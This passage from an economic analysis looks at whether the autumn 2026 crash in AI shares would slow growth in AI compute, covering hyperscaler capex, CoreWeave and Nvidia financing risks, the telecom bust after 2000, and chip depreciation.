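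An agreement could avoid a sudden jump by raising its ceiling in stages, which AI Impacts suggests as an alternative to letting it expire. In the earlier example, suppose governments let training compute grow by at most 10x a year from 2029, while the old trend would have continued at 5x a year. Companies would need more than four and a half years to catch up with the old trend.

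## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

A market crash could slow AI companies against their will by making money scarce, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause their training and could decide when to resume. Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026) cites an estimate that by November AI shares had lost about $13 trillion from their highs of the year. Companies' investment plans had barely changed, but most figures on those plans predate the worst of the fall.

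### From October to early December

Investors were already nervous about debt in mid-October. CoreWeave borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out their computing power. The yields on its bonds had been rising, meaning that investors demanded higher interest to lend to it. When a chart of those yields went viral, CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply and AI shares fell worldwide, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

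On 29 October shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12%, their worst day ever, after it reported slower advertising growth and heavy spending on AI. Amazon published its results that evening, and its shares fell by up to 7% in late trading, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

The next big fall came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq, which gives technology companies more weight, lost 5.5%. Much of the fall had reversed by 11 November, when CoreWeave rose 24.7% in a day (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*).

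Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia the next day. The company announced record sales on 17 November, but three days later its shares fell 14% after Reuters reported that American regulators were investigating its accounting. The Nasdaq 100 lost 5.6% that day and had its worst week since March 2020, according to NDTV Profit. The index was briefly more than 20% below its high, the usual definition of a bear market.

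The rebound was almost as fast. Nvidia's board had said it did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), but it reinstated him within days and the shares jumped. In the last week of November the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.6%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the fall to a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late and to doubts about OpenAI's revenue targets.

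### Interest rates, borrowing and the elections

In September the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in over three years. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* lists this among the main causes of the fall, because AI companies still have to borrow billions of dollars for data centres. It also lists the elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising to regulate AI more strictly and slow the building of data centres.

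Interest rates don't explain the worst days very well. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell on both 20 November, to 4.93%, and 4 December, to 5.01%, and cheaper borrowing should have helped AI companies. On 4 December most shares outside technology rose (AP, *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street*, 2026), so investors seem to have been worried about AI in particular rather than the whole economy.

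Higher rates also hurt some borrowers much more than others. Amazon had $173 billion of long-term debt at the end of September. Paying one percentage point more on all of it would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year, or about 1% of the cash its operations bring in. A smaller company that borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal instalments over six years would pay about $210 million a year at 7% interest and about $243 million at 12%. That 16% increase in its largest cost could wipe out its profit.

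The October falls had another cause. Investors sold shares in Alphabet and Amazon partly because the two companies were spending so much on AI. A fall in share prices is therefore, at least at first, a poor sign of how much compute companies are buying. They may buy less later if lower share prices lead managers to cut spending or stop the companies from raising money.

### What the largest spenders had planned

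Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment, was negative at three of the four companies.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capex planned for 2026 |
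|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79bn | about −$33.5bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $35bn | negative | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | about $45bn | positive | $170bn |

Accounts of Amazon's free cash flow differ because they cover different periods. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, and many news stories quoted that figure beside quarterly results. 董, in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, estimates an outflow of $33.5 billion for the July–September quarter alone. That estimate is consistent with Amazon's twelve-month total, which worsened by about $35 billion between June and September.

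A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, and Amazon made a profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter. It had also had a twelve-month outflow once before, of $23.5 billion in 2022 (IBTimes UK, *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*, 2026). That precedent offers limited reassurance, because Amazon recovered partly by cutting capex in 2023.

The four companies' plans for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves up to about $225 billion for the last quarter, little more than they spent in the third. Amazon may well exceed its plan, since it would have to cut spending sharply to stay within it. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

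Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet has said its capex will "increase significantly". According to IBTimes Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026), Alphabet gave no dollar figure, and expectations that it will spend $300 billion or more come from outside the company. Before the November fall, Fitzgerald forecast that the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in total. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, so even this optimistic forecast has capex growing less than half as fast as it did this year.

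### Which figures came after the fall

The four companies set out their plans in late October and normally update them only in late January or early February.

| Evidence | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies' capex plans | Late October | Before the November fall |
| Nvidia's record sales | Quarter to 25 October | Before |
| CoreWeave's refusal to sell ordinary bonds at current prices | About 10 November | After the first November fall |
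| Nvidia's sales forecasts | 17 November | After the first fall, before the worst day |
| Sale of a loan secured on CoreWeave's contract with Meta | From 30 November | After the worst week |

The best evidence from November comes from Nvidia, which expects sales of about $130 billion in the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its forecast of sales growth for the financial year starting in early 2027, from about 70% to 75%. If compute per dollar kept growing by 1.49x a year, 75% more revenue would mean about 2.6 times as much new compute. The figure would be lower if Nvidia raises its prices, as it plans to.

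As of 25 October, Nvidia had promised to pay its suppliers $390 billion, mainly for memory and manufacturing, up from $279 billion three months earlier. This total does not measure orders from customers. The commitments show that Nvidia's managers were confident enough at that date to risk a lot of money, but they don't show whether that confidence lasted.

The bond market was more worrying. CoreWeave decided to borrow against its customers' contracts instead of selling ordinary bonds. The new loan should get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's other debt, because it depends on payments from Meta, a far safer payer than CoreWeave. In late November, lenders would therefore still finance AI data centres if a rich company backed the loan, but the cost of insuring CoreWeave's own debt kept rising to new highs.

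There is hardly any evidence yet that builders have cancelled projects because of the fall. Amazon dropped its Loudoun County campus in October after residents objected, not because it lacked money. Banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but this was days after the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips there. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager at Treasury Partners, told reporters on 20 November that data-centre building was slowing and funding was getting scarcer. He could be right, but he was explaining the day's share prices, not reporting a count of building sites.

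### Reasons to expect investment to continue

The largest companies have customers waiting. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record* reports that Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter and that its order backlog reached $561 billion. At that rate, the backlog would take more than four and a half years to fill. Amazon's cloud business grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were using new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it.

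Some of the owners could also pay for several bad quarters themselves. Alphabet had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). That would cover outflows at the third-quarter rate of $9.1 billion for about seven years.

Alphabet would also find it hard to stop spending. It has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, more than four times its capex for 2026. It has signed another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that haven't started yet. Companies renegotiate contracts in a crisis, and some of these run for many years, but commitments this large should still keep Alphabet spending heavily through 2027 even if its managers change their minds.

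Competition adds to the pressure to keep spending. Lu Zhang, who runs the venture capital firm Fusion Fund, said in September that big technology companies had to invest in computing power because none could risk a competitor controlling it. She said this before the shares fell, and a company might be more willing to cut back if its rivals did so first, but no company has much reason to be the first.

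A large fall in spending might also cause a smaller fall in compute, because Nvidia has room to lower its prices. It keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after paying to make its chips. If customers halved their budgets and Nvidia halved its prices, they could buy as many chips as before and Nvidia would still cover its production costs. Nvidia has promised to buy $203 billion of parts and capacity in its next financial year alone, so it would probably rather sell chips at lower prices than leave them unsold.

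State support is the least certain of these reasons. The American government already subsidises chip factories, and if it saw AI as a contest with China, it could also lend to data-centre builders or buy computing power itself. DARPA did something similar on a small scale in the 1980s. But voters have just rewarded politicians who want fewer data centres, so a rescue would be unpopular. It would also be expensive, because long-term government borrowing costs are at their highest since 2002.

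### Reasons it might stop

Until recently the four companies paid for AI out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion a year ago to $151 billion by June and $62 billion by September. Another quarter like the last would make it negative. The companies would then have to fund any further growth in capex through faster revenue growth, savings or outside financing.

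Amazon's long-term debt has already risen from $66 billion to $173 billion in nine months, while its cash fell from $87 billion to $56 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. Both can borrow more, but selling new shares raises less money after a crash. They are also much stronger than CoreWeave or Oracle, whose shares had fallen by more than 60% from their highs.

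Another danger is that suppliers finance their own customers. Nvidia owns part of Anthropic and CoreWeave, which buy its chips directly or through others. It also lends to AI companies and has agreed to buy any computing power that CoreWeave can't sell. As of mid-November, its guarantees for other companies could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for one campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

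Such deals make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money Nvidia receives for chips started out as its own. They also spread losses. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia might have to cover part of it just when its own sales were falling.

The damage would depend on the kind of deal. When Nvidia lends a customer $1 billion to buy chips, it has spent only about $250 million making them, so a default would cost it much less cash than the $1 billion shown in its accounts. A guarantee on a data centre is worse, because Nvidia would have to pay cash for buildings and power. Nvidia made $65 billion in profit last quarter, so at present it could pay out on all its guarantees within six months, but its profits would be much lower in a crash severe enough to trigger them.

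Some of the customer contracts have the same weakness. Unprofitable AI start-ups are among the largest buyers of cloud computing, and they can honour long contracts only if investors keep funding them. A backlog of $561 billion is worth less if some of the customers need to raise money next year to pay what they owe.

### How much compute a cut would cost

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 2.5x a year and that a dollar buys 1.49x as much compute each year. These assumptions leave out price cuts and construction time.

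| Spending on chips next year | New compute bought, relative to this year | Growth of the stock | Behind trend after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 37% | 2.0x | 2.2x | 1–2 months |
| Stays flat | 1.5x | 1.9x | about 4 months |
| Halves | 0.75x | 1.4x | about 7 months |

The first row uses the growth rate implied by Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar figure. If spending halved and stayed at that level for a second year, the stock of computing power would be about 14 months behind where it would otherwise have been. It would still have roughly doubled in two years, but AI companies would have far less than they are planning for.

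### Telecommunications after 2000

In the late 1990s, American telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. They expected internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and two of the largest network companies, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt. Telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003.

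Suppliers had funded their customers then too. The equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers billions of dollars in loans and guarantees to buy its products. In 2001 it refused to lend more to one of them, Winstar, which went bankrupt within weeks. Lucent lost much of what it was owed and soon had far fewer customers able to buy its equipment.

This is the best precedent for the view that investment in a real and growing technology can collapse for years. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash, but that didn't save the companies that had borrowed to carry it. Rising revenue at Google Cloud and Amazon therefore doesn't guarantee that AI investment will continue, although both companies are much more profitable than Global Crossing ever was.

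The crash hardly slowed the internet, because the cable stayed in the ground. By most estimates only a few per cent of the fibre was in use, so network companies could carry several years of growth without laying more. They could also raise a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. New owners bought the networks very cheaply. A company from Singapore bought about three fifths of Global Crossing for $250 million in 2003, although the firm had listed assets of $22 billion when it went bankrupt. Cheap capacity later helped companies such as YouTube offer free video to millions of people.

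After 2000, internet companies could grow for years using capacity left over from the boom. AI companies have no comparable reserve, because they already use nearly all the chips they can get. If they stopped buying chips, they would keep the compute they had, but it would stop growing soon afterwards, once the chips on order had arrived.

A crash could increase research compute if it also reduced demand for AI services, because companies could use the idle chips for research. A company that split its chips evenly between serving customers and R&D, and then lost half of those customers, could increase its R&D compute by 50% at once, which equals about five months of growth at 2.5x a year. But it would also have lost half its revenue, and might not be able to pay for the electricity.

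### Why chips lose value faster than fibre

Fibre laid in 1999 still works, and new fibre isn't hugely better or cheaper. But AI chips improve quickly. New hardware can do the work of a three-year-old chip for about 30% of the old chip's original price, and the work of a six-year-old chip for about 9%. The old chip also uses more electricity for the same work, which lowers its value further.

Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. If it spreads their cost evenly over that time, they would still be recorded at half their original value after three years, when a buyer might pay 30% or less. The gap matters most to lenders who have accepted chips as security. Used chips can sell for much more than this estimate while new ones are scarce. But if Nvidia cut its prices in a slump, used chips would lose value too, just when lenders were most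 likely to need to sell them.

About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking. The other 35% went on data centres, which the company expects to last between seven and 40 years. Buildings, power lines and cooling are AI's closest equivalent to fibre-optic cable. Because power is now so hard to obtain, a site with a working grid connection might keep its value better than anything inside it, and a new owner could install new chips there much faster than they could build a new site.

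A chip that has lost 70% of its value still does as many operations a second as it did when new. If the stock of AI chips has grown 2.5x a year, about 84% of the chips in use today are less than two years old, and few of those would wear out during a slump of two or three years. The short life of AI hardware is therefore a serious problem for lenders in a short crash, but it would seriously reduce the supply of compute only in a long one.

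### Two views of a burst bubble

Benjamin Todd's argument that past decisions would keep compute growing through a crash has been tested only weakly so far. AI shares had already fallen worldwide in mid-October when Alphabet and Amazon confirmed their plans for 2026 and promised to spend more in 2027. But those announcements helped push down their shares, and the worst of the crash came later. The first real test will be the spending plans the two companies publish early in 2027. Most of the chips and buildings due in 2027 are already on order or under construction.

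The concerns Todd himself raised about borrowing and about capex relative to revenue have also become more serious. His argument was strongest when the four companies could pay for AI from their profits. As a group they can now barely do so, and Amazon no longer can.

Most forum users who discuss a burst bubble agree with Todd that it would not end AI research, but they give more weight than he does to its effect on growth. Shareholders did press for profit in October, as one forum post had predicted. How much that pressure matters may depend on who controls the company. Alphabet's founders and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold a majority of the votes at their companies and can ignore other shareholders, but nobody has that control at Amazon or Microsoft.

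| | Momentum | A crash that bites |
|---|---|---|
| Compute over the next year or two | Keeps growing, because companies have already ordered it | Also keeps growing, but below plan |
| Compute after that | Investment recovers before the gap appears | Falls well behind, because nobody started new projects in time |
| Leading laboratories | Carry on | The richest carry on, others sell or merge |
| Best evidence from autumn 2026 | Capex plans held after the fall of mid-October | Free cash flow is vanishing and weak borrowers pay more |

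The two sides disagree mainly about the second row, which nobody can check before 2028. There is already some evidence on the third row. Anthropic went public in the worst week of the crash, in the largest share sale on record, and priced its shares above its planned range. They rose 17% on the first day, lost most of the gain by Friday, and were up about 14% by 1 December. One of the best-known laboratories could still raise that much money in such a week, which suggests that investors had not given up on AI.

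OpenAI looks more exposed. Altman had ruled out going public in 2026, citing "everything happening with safety", so the company still depends on private investors, lenders and partners such as Nvidia. Google DeepMind is the safest of the three, since its parent could pay for it out of savings. A long slump would probably leave Google, Meta and perhaps Anthropic still training large models, while lenders took over CoreWeave and similar companies.

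That outcome would satisfy people on both sides of the debate. The laboratories would survive, and their compute would still grow more slowly than they had planned. If that slowdown lasted, it could delay advanced AI by years, according to the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. A survivor that bought a failed rival's chips could train a larger model than any before it, but only once, because the next tenfold increase would require new chips and the money to buy them.
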